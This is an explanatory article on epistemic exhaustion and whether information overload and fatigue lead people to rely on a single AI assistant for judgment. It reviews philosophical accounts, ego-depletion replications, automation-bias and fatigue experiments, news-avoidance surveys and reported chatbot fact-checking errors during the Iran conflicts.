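# Epistemic exhaustion and reliance on a single AI assistant for judgment

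## What epistemic exhaustion is, and how it could lead to one AI deciding what is true

Epistemic exhaustion is a philosopher's term for the mental fatigue that comes from working out what to believe, holding on to it, or explaining it to others when circumstances make this unusually hard. A newer worry is that people worn out by conflicting claims may stop comparing sources and let one AI assistant tell them what is true. Here, "AI assistant" means a chatbot or answer engine built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

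The Iran war of 2026 produced a small example. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the technology journalist Becca Caddy began following the news through ChatGPT, partly to see how a chatbot compared with news sites and partly because she found the pace of events overwhelming. There was a great deal to check, but she wrote in TechRadar's *'I hadn't verified a single thing'* that at some point she realised she had not clicked through to check anything. Caddy is hardly a typical case, because she was running a test and caught herself.

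On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five members of staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Posts on X soon claimed that footage of the attack came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Others blamed a misfired Iranian missile, though later investigations by the New York Times, Reuters and others pointed to American missiles. Many users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about these claims. In one reply, Grok said a video from Minab showed the aftermath of a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Other replies correctly cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that had traced key footage to the school in Minab. Someone who asked Grok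 only once could have come away believing either that the footage was from Minab or that it was from an older attack elsewhere.

### Satta's account

Satta (2024), in *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power*, defines epistemic exhaustion as "cognitive fatigue" from trying to settle what one believes, keep believing it or convey it to others, in conditions that make this unusually taxing. Studying for a hard exam is tiring, but Satta does not treat it as a paradigm case, because the difficulty comes from the subject. Repeatedly testifying to people who are determined not to understand does qualify, because the audience makes an ordinary task much harder than it needs to be.

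The definition covers three kinds of exhaustion. Belief-determination exhaustion comes from weighing evidence, looking for more of it and talking things through to find out what one thinks. Belief-retention exhaustion comes from sticking to a view under pressure, which includes deciding whether to reopen a question one had considered closed. Belief-communication exhaustion comes from trying to get others to share a belief, or at least to see it as reasonable. The three often occur together, but a person can be sure of her views and still be worn out by her failure to get them across. Satta does not discuss AI, but this difference is important for the worry about it. Somebody who is tired of working out what is true has a motive to ask a chatbot for the answer, while somebody who is tired of arguing already has an answer and may want a chatbot only to draft the next reply.

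On Satta's account, people wear down when thinking takes more effort and achieves less. Some of the causes are conversational. In a "Gish gallop", a speaker makes a dozen claims in quick succession, each of which takes far longer to answer than to make. A "sealioner" politely demands evidence for even the most banal statement. One such encounter seldom exhausts anyone, but Satta has in mind repeated encounters with many people over a long time. Other causes are social. Political polarisation shrinks the set of sources that both sides will accept. A society can also fall into what he calls epistemic chaos, in which many claims conflict and no widely accepted authority sorts the true ones from the false. Both features are needed. For example, rival claims about a medicine are manageable as long as nearly everyone trusts the regulator.

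Satta argues that epistemic exhaustion tends to help those who already hold power, because tired people do not build the coalitions that could challenge them. He supports the argument with examples from essays and journalism, but he does not estimate how common the condition is or test what people do once they are exhausted.

Satta describes four common responses to epistemic exhaustion. Reactive partisans rely more on their own side and shut out the rest. Sceptics conclude that bias is everywhere and the truth can't be discovered. Others disengage. They may think the truth can be found, but they stop looking for it or talking about it. Some people press on. He quotes the writer Ijeoma Oluo on having the same argument about race and class that she had spent hours on the evening before.

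Satta's four responses to epistemic exhaustion do not include deferring to a single outside adviser. He does advise readers to recognise when they ought to suspend judgment or defer to others, but this is a recommendation to people who know their limits, not a description of what tired people do. The most similar response on his list is reactive partisanship. Accepting the story one's own group tells takes much less effort than weighing it, and accepting a chatbot's answer saves effort in a similar way. But the partisan takes her answers from people whose loyalties she shares, and nothing in Satta's account shows that she would take them from a company's software instead. The claim that exhaustion could lead people to defer to one AI therefore adds a fifth response and needs its own evidence.

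The fifth response is worth taking seriously, in part because epistemic chaos is partly a shortage of impartial judges of what is true, and some people already see chatbots as such judges. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular chatbot users in the United States and India on behalf of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). Several of the Americans considered chatbots unbiased because they draw on outlets with different points of view. Many of the Indians, who were also worried about slanted news, wanted to bypass traditional sources altogether. An assistant may also make people less sceptical. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely having access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' readiness to suspend judgment.

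### Two neighbouring ideas

Information overload means having more information on a question than one can process in the time available, whereas epistemic exhaustion is a state a person is in. A shopper who has to compare forty phone contracts over lunch is overloaded, but will recover by dinner. A scientist who has spent years answering the same bad argument may be exhausted even if the argument is short. Concern about overload is old. In 1755, Denis Diderot predicted that books would multiply until learning from them was almost as hard as studying the universe directly. Surveys often measure a mixture of overload and exhaustion. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, found that about half of American adults were worn out by the amount of news. Their fatigue may or may not involve the conflict and missing authorities that Satta describes.

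"Epistemic learned helplessness" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for refusing to be moved by arguments that one cannot assess. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013 and available on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were equally persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that his sense of being persuaded was worthless in ancient history.

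The reasoning has a simple form in probability theory. An argument's persuasiveness should shift one's confidence in its conclusion according to the ratio

P(it sounds convincing | the conclusion is true) ÷ P(it sounds convincing | the conclusion is false).

If false theories sound exactly as convincing as true ones, the ratio is 1, and hearing a convincing argument should not change a person's opinion.

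Alexander's refusal to evaluate certain arguments does not require being tired. It is a policy he reached by assessing his own judgment, and he limits it to a few subjects where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. An exhausted person may be perfectly able to assess an argument but lack the energy. Both situations can lead a person to defer to others. Alexander accepts what professors of archaeology believe instead of evaluating the arguments himself, and he has a decent reason to. So when someone hands a question to an AI assistant, that alone does not show whether she did it because she was tired, because she was realistic about her own limits or because it was convenient.

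### Trust, reliance, deference and the sole arbiter

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. It treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, such as accepting or rejecting the advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, people sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to. A survey that asks whether people trust AI therefore does not measure what they do with it. The paper defines over-reliance as accepting advice that is wrong.

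Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently, treating trust as reliance with something added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Annette Baier's proposal that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. By her test, a user who is annoyed when ChatGPT gets a date wrong had merely relied on it, while one who feels betrayed had trusted it. The split between attitude and behaviour is more useful for testing claims about exhaustion, because an experiment can measure each separately.

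Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automated systems, concluded that trust guides reliance when a system's complexity makes it impractical to understand fully. A tired person is plausibly in a similar position. She could check the answer but will not, so she has to judge it by her general attitude to the source.

Deference is narrower than reliance. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes between letting an AI's output replace the user's own reasons for or against a belief and weighing it as one more reason. Suppose two patients ask a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe. One considers the answer alongside her doctor's advice and the leaflet in the box, while the other forgets about both. If each then takes the pill, an observer sees the same reliance, but only the patient who dropped her other reasons deferred. Deference is therefore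 harder to detect, and researchers who count how often people accept an AI's answer can easily mistake one for the other. Deference also varies within a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a classification by Yang and Ma of five types of relationship between users and AI, in which the type depends on the task, the domain and the user's expertise.

A person who treats a source as sole arbiter goes further still, letting its answer settle questions without consulting anyone else. The CNTI interviews show that people can rely on chatbots a great deal without doing this. Well over half of the 53 interviewees used chatbots to retrieve information or updates, but none relied on chatbots alone to find out what was happening. One interviewee in India wanted to know how long the chair of the US Federal Reserve would keep his job, and pressed ChatGPT for a plain yes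 or no, then put the same question to Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. When Google's assistant answered that the matter was too complex for a yes or no, the interviewee took this as a sign that the company was involved in politics. This desire for a definite verdict is rather worrying, but the interviewee still consulted three systems.

### The claim as five links

With these distinctions in hand, the claim comes apart into five steps:

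1. Information overload tires people.
2. Tired people check less.
3. They hand the question to an AI assistant.
4. They use only one assistant, and nothing else.
5. When many people do this, the result harms belief across society.

Each step in this chain can fail independently of the others. Overload may not tire people who are good at ignoring things, and tired people can keep going, as Oluo did. It takes experiments to find out how much fatigue reduces checking.

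A person faced with conflicting advice can also act without settling the question or asking an AI. Virginia Public Radio's *Conflicting guidance on everything from Tylenol to vaccines* (2026) describes Jenna Warshall, a pregnant teacher who had headaches every night. Her doctor had told her that Tylenol was safe, but President Trump had told pregnant women to "fight like hell not to take it". Warshall said that she trusted doctors and science, but because of the "what if", she did what felt safe and put up with the headaches. The story mentions no AI assistant. If she had asked one, it might have sent her back to a specialist. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reported that the physician Erick Holder saw this benefit in such tools when he presented a study of ChatGPT-5's advice on the same drug.

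Asking an AI can also lead people to check more than they otherwise would. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok to fact-check a post every day. Some of them would otherwise have opened three news sites, but others would have believed the post and scrolled past. The number of requests doesn't show how many users are in each group.

The step to relying on a single assistant is the one most often assumed. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, argues that search engines showed people a range of sources to compare, while language models act as "oracles" that merge everything into one authoritative response. But people who get a single response from an assistant do not necessarily rely on that assistant alone, and the CNTI interviewees did not. Those interviews are only weak evidence against the link, because the researchers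 recruited only people who followed current events at least somewhat closely, which would have excluded anyone who had given up on the news out of fatigue.

Finally, people might all rely on an assistant without being worse off. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that reporters at NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A tired person may well be better off with a chatbot than with a search engine.

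A single assistant doesn't always give everyone the same answer. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users asked Grok hundreds of times about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31 percent of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport before a correction appeared under the post, and that Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Besides being bad for accuracy, such inconsistency may leave people who rely on the same system divided, which is a different harm from everyone believing the same mistake.

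The links about fatigue could be wrong and the last link could still hold. One CNTI interviewee valued chatbots for giving "80% of the information in 20% of the effort", which also appeals to people who aren't tired. If enough people settle on one assistant out of convenience, the effects on society would follow even if nobody were exhausted.

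## Whether overload and fatigue make people lean on an AI

Information overload is usually pictured as an upside-down U, with decision quality plotted against the amount of information. The first few facts about a question help a great deal, later facts help less, and beyond some point more facts make decisions worse. Past the peak, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), people get confused, lose track of their priorities and have more trouble recalling what they read earlier.

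Researchers have had trouble showing that decisions get worse when people have too much information. In 1974, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn Berning gave 192 housewives varying amounts of information about brands and concluded that too much led to poorer choices. A critic who reanalysed an earlier experiment in the same series argued that the extra information had helped. By 1984 Jacoby had decided that experimenters can overload shoppers, but that shoppers seldom overload themselves, because they look at a few details and stop.

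Stopping early is a sensible defence against information overload. People can do it by asking a chatbot for a summary, reading only the headline, or asking a relative who follows the subject. Overload gives people a reason to want a shortcut, even when it does not tire them, but it does not give them a reason to choose an AI over the other shortcuts.

### Two accounts of mental fatigue

Hours of hard thinking leave people feeling tired, but psychologists disagree about what that feeling is. The two main accounts make different predictions about what a tired person will do with an answer she could check.

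In one account, mental effort draws on a limited supply. The best-known version comes from Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who in 1998 sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and let some of them eat only radishes. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while the cookie eaters kept at it for nineteen. Baumeister proposed that resisting the cookies had used up some of the students' self-control, an effect he called ego depletion. The popular idea of decision fatigue extends this to choices. *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, which examines students' use of generative AI, describes the assumption behind it, that people can make only so many good decisions in a given period before their judgment gets worse.

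In a rival account, Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects what else the mind could be doing, not the depletion of a resource. As a task drags on, the alternatives look better and further effort seems less worthwhile. On this view, a tired person can still compare three sources and will do so if enough depends on the answer, but she needs a stronger reason than she would when rested.

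Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, a job designed to be monotonous. Among students with an unreliable automated aid, accuracy on the harder of two image-checking tasks held up for 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, when the map showed that the flights were nearly over. A depleted mental resource should not recover just because the task is nearly over. Wohleber et al. suggest that a burst of motivation made up for the depletion, which is possible, but the cost account explains the recovery more simply.

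The two accounts may also be closer than they sound. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had people work for more than six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. Those doing the hard versions shifted towards choices that took little effort and brought rewards soon, and glutamate, a signalling chemical, built up in part of their prefrontal cortex. If that result holds, prolonged thinking causes a physical change that makes further thinking harder, although the change is a substance building up rather than running out.

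### What the ego-depletion replications found

Ego depletion once looked like one of the best-established findings in psychology. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. However, it relied mostly on published studies, and journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect.

Hagger and colleagues then organised a test in which 23 laboratories followed one plan, registered in advance. In the tiring condition, participants pressed a key when a word contained the letter "e", unless another vowel was too close to it. In the easy condition, they responded to every "e". Both groups then did a second task, in which they had to ignore distracting numbers. The results, published in 2016, covered 2,141 people. The difference between the groups on the second task was 0.04 standard deviations, with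 a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete people, because it did not first build up a habit for them to resist. So Vohs led a second project, in which each laboratory used one of two procedures that supporters of the theory considered suitable. The results, published in 2021, covered 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and showed a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the modest effect the researchers had specified beforehand.

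If we compare a random person from the tired group with a random person from the rested group, the tired person would do worse about 67 times in 100 with a difference of 0.62, but only about 52 times in 100 with a difference of 0.06. If the exercise had no effect, the figure would be 50.

These projects are evidence against the claim that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken performance on the next task. They provide much less evidence about the effects of a night without sleep or eight hours of reading contradictory reports, which neither project studied. In an exploratory analysis of the 2021 data, the effect appeared larger among participants who said they felt more tired, but this could easily be a fluke. Neither project tested anything like epistemic exhaustion in Satta's sense, which can build up over years of having the same argument.

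Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that lost sleep impairs performance on complex tasks considerably less than on simple tests of reaction time and vigilance. Comparing a chatbot's answer with two other sources is closer to a complex task. The claim that people turn to an AI in the evening because they have "run out" of judgment is therefore less well supported than the claim that checking comes to feel like too much effort.

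### Tired of the news

Weariness with information is easiest to see on a large scale in news. Using a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute (2026) found that interest in news was still declining in many countries and that trust was at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* puts overall trust at 37 percent and reports that it fell in 29 of the 48 markets, with some of the sharpest drops in the Philippines and Ireland.

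The 2025 edition of the same report found that 40 percent of people sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. The most common reason, which 39 percent of avoiders gave, was that news put them in a bad mood. 31 percent said the amount of news wore them out.

The survey is evidence that these people disengage from news, not that they defer to AI. Somebody who defers to an AI still wants to know what happened and accepts its answer, whereas news avoiders have stopped asking. Most avoiders also weren't using chatbots for news each week in 2025. Only 7 percent of people were, so even if all of them were avoiders, more than four out of five avoiders were not. Weekly use had grown to 10 percent by 2026, so the overlap may have grown too.

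Jim Egan, the 2026 report's lead author, made a similar distinction when commenting on it: some people disengage, others rely on whatever appears in their feeds, and many are unsure what to trust. People who rely on their feeds already hand over a good deal of judgment to software, though it only selects what they see and doesn't answer questions. People who avoid the news might still occasionally ask a chatbot about something they need to know, such as what a ballot measure would do, and survey questions about general news habits would probably miss this.

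### When checking an answer is worth the effort

A little arithmetic helps to separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of having a good assistant. Suppose a person has an answer from an AI and is deciding whether to check it. The AI is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her L. Checking costs c, which includes time, effort and annoyance, and catches a share d of the errors. If she never checks, she loses (1 − p)L on average. Checking saves her the share d of that loss, so it pays only if

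d(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, an error does 50 units of harm, and a check catches 80 percent of errors. Each check then prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 units of harm. A rested user will check if the effort is as bad for her as 3 units of harm. If fatigue raises that to 6, she will reasonably accept the answer unchecked. Her average loss is then 5 units, whereas checking would bring it to 7, with 6 from effort and 1 from the errors that slip through.

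If the AI improves until it is right 97 percent of the time, the check is worth only 0.8 × 0.03 × 50 = 1.2, and neither user checks. An observer would see the tired user skip the check as before and might well blame her fatigue, but she would now skip it even when rested. The observer can't tell from unchecked use alone whether fatigue or the AI's accuracy is the cause.

With these numbers, the rested user checks when the AI's accuracy is below 92.5 percent, and the tired user checks when it is below 85 percent, so fatigue changes behaviour only between those two figures. The range moves up when more is at stake. If an error costs 500 instead of 50, the tired user checks below 98.5 percent and the rested user below 99.25 percent. So fatigue could matter a great deal for one person's medical questions and not at all for her film trivia questions, even if she uses the same assistant for both.

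The model leaves out some factors. Behaviour depends on how accurate the user thinks the AI is, so someone who believes a 90 percent accurate assistant is 97 percent accurate will skip checks she ought to make, however rested she is. Fatigue may also make the checks themselves worse. If a tired person catches only half of the errors in the first example, checking is worth 2.5, and she has reason to stop checking even if it feels no harder than usual. Other states can also look like overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that people who are short of time or don't care about the task may accept wrong answers without trusting the system at all.

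Still, some evidence supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when verifying it took less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. Explanations of the AI's reasoning protected people from wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that users may rely on a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process.

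### Tests on tired people

To isolate the effect of fatigue, an experimenter has to keep the aid's accuracy constant, tire people out and see whether they accept more of its advice. Several teams have done this, mostly to help pilots, astronauts and military operators. Their aids were far simpler than a chatbot, but the results are surprising and still relevant.

In the drone experiment, one of these tests, an automated aid recommended an answer for every image, and the students could confirm or change it. The aid was right about 87 percent of the time for half of the students and only 60 percent for the other half. Wohleber et al. had predicted that students would save effort by agreeing with the aid more often as they tired. The students did tire, since their engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations. But on the harder task, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, they agreed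 with the aid less and less. Given how often it was right, they accepted too many of its recommendations at the start and too few by the end. On the easier task, counting green diamonds, there was no clear trend.

Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the aid's advice was an extra task, which tired students stopped doing. Alternatively, students may have learned over the two hours that the aid made mistakes. Agreement fell further with the less reliable version, which is consistent with learning, though students had already practised with the same version for about an hour. In any case, the students who felt least engaged at the end were no more likely than the others to follow the aid.

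Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept military personnel awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. An automated aid highlighted possible targets, some of them wrongly. The 36 people analyzed accepted about 27 percent of the wrong cues when rested, 21 percent at one in the morning, and 23 percent at seven, after a full night awake. The evidence was inconclusive on whether fatigue changed this rate. There was better evidence that people kept rejecting correct cues about as often as before.

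Participants' ratings of their trust in the aid dropped from 3.4 to 2.9 over the night, even though it was equally accurate in every session. They did not clearly change how they used it. They also became more confident in their false alarms, which is more troubling, because people who cannot tell when they are probably wrong have less reason to look for help or check anything. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of tiredness from those of practice, because participants had done the task several times by morning and finished it in 73 minutes instead of 103.

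In other experiments, tired people checked more. Clegg and colleagues had students manage a simulated spacecraft's air supply at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The morning group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen systems more often. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, they also took more steps to confirm it than they had for a correct one, but the afternoon group did not. Only about 17 percent of repairs for that fault were correct across both groups, with no reliable difference between them. In the terms of the model, tired people were willing to put effort into checks that caught few errors.

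Clegg and colleagues were following up an experiment with the same simulator in which 32 engineering students worked once by day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. At night the students spent longer verifying the aid's diagnoses and looked up more of the relevant readings. Seven of the 16 students who met the aid's first mistake by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The groups are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if exhaustion made people rely more on the aid.

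Wohleber et al. cite contrary evidence from a driving-simulator study by Catherine Neubauer and colleagues (2012), in which fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving. Automated driving spares a person the whole task, whereas someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation still has to look at it. A chatbot can be used in either way. Someone who asks it to explain the news is closer to the driver than to the student double-checking an oxygen valve, so the driving result is relevant here, though it is only one study. Overload had the opposite effect in the drone simulator, where people used the automation less when Jinchao Lin and colleagues (2018) made the job very demanding.

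Most of these volunteers knew that an experimenter was recording their mistakes, and those in the spacecraft studies had received explicit warnings that the aid could fail. Some probably tried harder because they knew they were tired. A tired person at home who gets a confident-sounding answer about a tax rule from a chatbot has had no such warning and might never learn that the answer was wrong. The results therefore undermine the idea that tired people will automatically accept what a machine tells them, but they do not show that fatigue is harmless at home.

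### Difficult questions and AI advice

The case for overload is somewhat stronger when it rests on difficulty instead of tiredness. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found in three experiments that people leaned more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a crowd as the questions got harder. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, summarise two of Zhang's studies with a similar result. Participants often relied on an AI about the right amount when decisions were easy, but became much more overreliant when they were difficult. A plausible explanation is that a person with no idea of the answer has little to compare the recommendation with.

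But a question can be hard even for someone who is neither overloaded nor exhausted, for example because it requires calculus. Zhang and Reicherts also report that overreliance grew with repeated use. They had expected this in long, tiring sessions, but it also happened when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period. Habit or boredom may therefore produce the same pattern as fatigue.

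The experiment by Figliè and colleagues comes closest to testing overload with a language model. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conventional dashboard of charts or a chatbot that could answer questions about the same factory data, and set three tasks, each requiring more pieces of information than the last. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest. Chatbot users scored higher than dashboard users for accuracy on the easiest task (93 percent versus 86), but not on the hardest (47 percent versus 50).

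Participants then said how willing they would be to rely on their system for later decisions. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to rely on their system alone, but they were more willing to rely on it after verifying its output with another analytical tool. The experiment gave no sign that a heavy load of information pushes people towards treating a language model as their sole arbiter. However, it measured intentions rather than behaviour, and three short tasks are unlikely to exhaust a manager.

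*From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance* covers both fatigue and generative AI, but its hypothesis is narrower than the claim that exhaustion makes people lean on AI. The hypothesis is that decision fatigue may change how well students' critical-thinking habits protect them from passively accepting AI output, not necessarily that fatigue directly causes passive acceptance. Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender included time pressure, but people in a hurry aren't necessarily tired.

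None of these studies varies how much information people face, measures how tired it makes them and then records whether they act on a language model's answer. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for or against the idea that overload tires people and so leads them to rely on an AI assistant. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, and some of it suggests the opposite.

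### When the AI is what tires people

Using an AI can be tiring too. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, collected open-ended answers from 1,054 university students in the Philippines about using chatbots for coursework. One strain they identified was verification. Students described being exhausted by checking one output after another, having to reread because the AI gave different answers, and feeling drained because they had to confirm everything. These complaints total 145, roughly one for every seven students.

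Other students did the opposite, with fifty-nine reporting that they asked AI before trying to think. Miranda and colleagues combine such accounts into a cycle in which AI first saves students effort, then takes over more of their work and gives them more output to read and check. In their account, this wears students out and makes it harder to resist relying on AI. The cycle is plausible and fits the cost model well, since each answer a student checks could make the next check feel harder.

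The study can't show that the cycle happens, however, because it did not follow students over time and had no comparison group who did the same coursework without AI. The questions also invited complaints. One was whether students had ever felt "tired, overwhelmed, or unmotivated" when using the tools, and another was in what ways frequent use had harmed their learning, focus or motivation. The answers are good evidence that checking AI output can be tiring, but we can't reliably estimate from them how common this is.

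A survey that finds heavy AI users to be more tired is hard to interpret, because exhaustion might lead people to use the chatbot, or using it might exhaust them. Miranda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tian and Zhang in which greater dependence on AI went with weaker critical thinking, and mental fatigue partly accounted for the connection. In that explanation, dependence is supposed to come before fatigue, which is the reverse of the claim that fatigue makes people lean on AI.

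People who tire of evaluating advice may also stop taking it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people making personal finance decisions accepted less of an AI's advice as the effort of evaluating it built up, even though the advice was always sound.

Hospitals call a version of this problem alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Smith and colleagues describe a similar "cry wolf" effect in a simulated drone task, where people complied less with an aid that raised many false alarms. Part of this is a reasonable response to poor advice, not a result of tiredness. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, especially when the reminders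 were repeats. But the clinicians did not become steadily less responsive to a new alert over the months, which suggests that the number of uninformative messages did more harm than gradual fatigue.

An alert interrupts a doctor whether she wants it or not, while a chatbot usually waits for a question, so a tired chatbot user has more options. She can close the window, ask for a shorter answer, or read only the first paragraph and treat the matter as settled. Only the last is deference, and the Philippine students' answers do not show how often tired people choose it.

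## What makes people adopt an AI's answer without checking

People who aren't tired also accept AI answers without checking them. One well-documented cause is low self-confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reviews research in which people relied more on a system they believed to be accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about, and less when they were sure of their own skills. Some of that research suggests that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI.

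Relying on whoever seems better at a task is sensible if people judge their own ability and the other's about right. But users rarely know how often an assistant is wrong about a given subject, so they have to judge it by what they can see in its answers. A chatbot's advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible than the bare output of older systems, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In experiments that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites, explanations led people to rely on an AI more without improving their decisions. Citations also raised trust in these experiments, even when they gave the answer little support, so they can reassure users who never open the links.

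People are also more likely to accept an answer that comes quickly. In 2020, Emir Efendić and colleagues found that people trusted slow predictions less than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more when they came from a human. Chatbots now often pause to "think" about hard questions, so users may have learned to see delays differently. Apparent neutrality also makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people, and some of the Americans in the CNTI interviews seemed to apply it when they called chatbots unbiased.

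These cues are weak evidence that a particular answer is correct. If a model writes its wrong answers as smoothly and quickly as its right ones, neither quality is a reason to believe an answer, just as the persuasiveness of the theories in Alexander's essay was no reason to believe them.

Human-factors researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1990s under the name "automation bias", the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes research in which people were especially likely to skip verification when they had a lot to keep track of at once, a condition called cognitive load. This is compatible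 with the experiments in which tired people checked an aid more, because people can be under cognitive load without being tired.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known lines of research seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well applicants would do in a business degree, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if it had done better than a human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation. People estimating things like a stranger's weight from a photograph moved their estimates further towards advice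 when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

The 2015 and 2019 findings are more compatible than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes mostly chose it, and people in the 2019 experiments did not see the algorithm's mistakes either. So people seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors.

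Whether users of AI assistants become sceptical may therefore depend on whether they find out about the errors. A user will know by tomorrow evening if a chatbot was wrong about tomorrow's weather, but may never learn that it misdescribed a trade agreement. Errors that match what the user already thinks are probably the hardest to notice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion.

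The subject of the question also matters. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) notes that earlier research found people generally sceptical of AI in moral matters. But people's behaviour may not match their views of AI in the abstract. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's own estimates with chat records they had donated, and found that they used language models as authorities on subjective personal questions more than they realised.

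Expertise can reduce reliance, but this doesn't always benefit the expert. In the 2019 research, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Most experiments don't show this difference because they test novices, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Confidence before and after taking advice

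Colombatto and colleagues measured how confidence changes when people take advice from a language model. In their first experiment, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. A notice on the screen warned that such systems make mistakes. People asked for the plan 81 percent of the time. They were more likely to ask when they had more confidence in the AI or less confidence in themselves.

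People who asked for the AI's advice used a lot of it. By an automated measure, 53 percent of their plans were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's, compared with 5 percent of plans by people who declined the advice. Copying made sense, because the most complete plan for each event won $10, and people who took the advice covered 55 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 percent for those who declined it.

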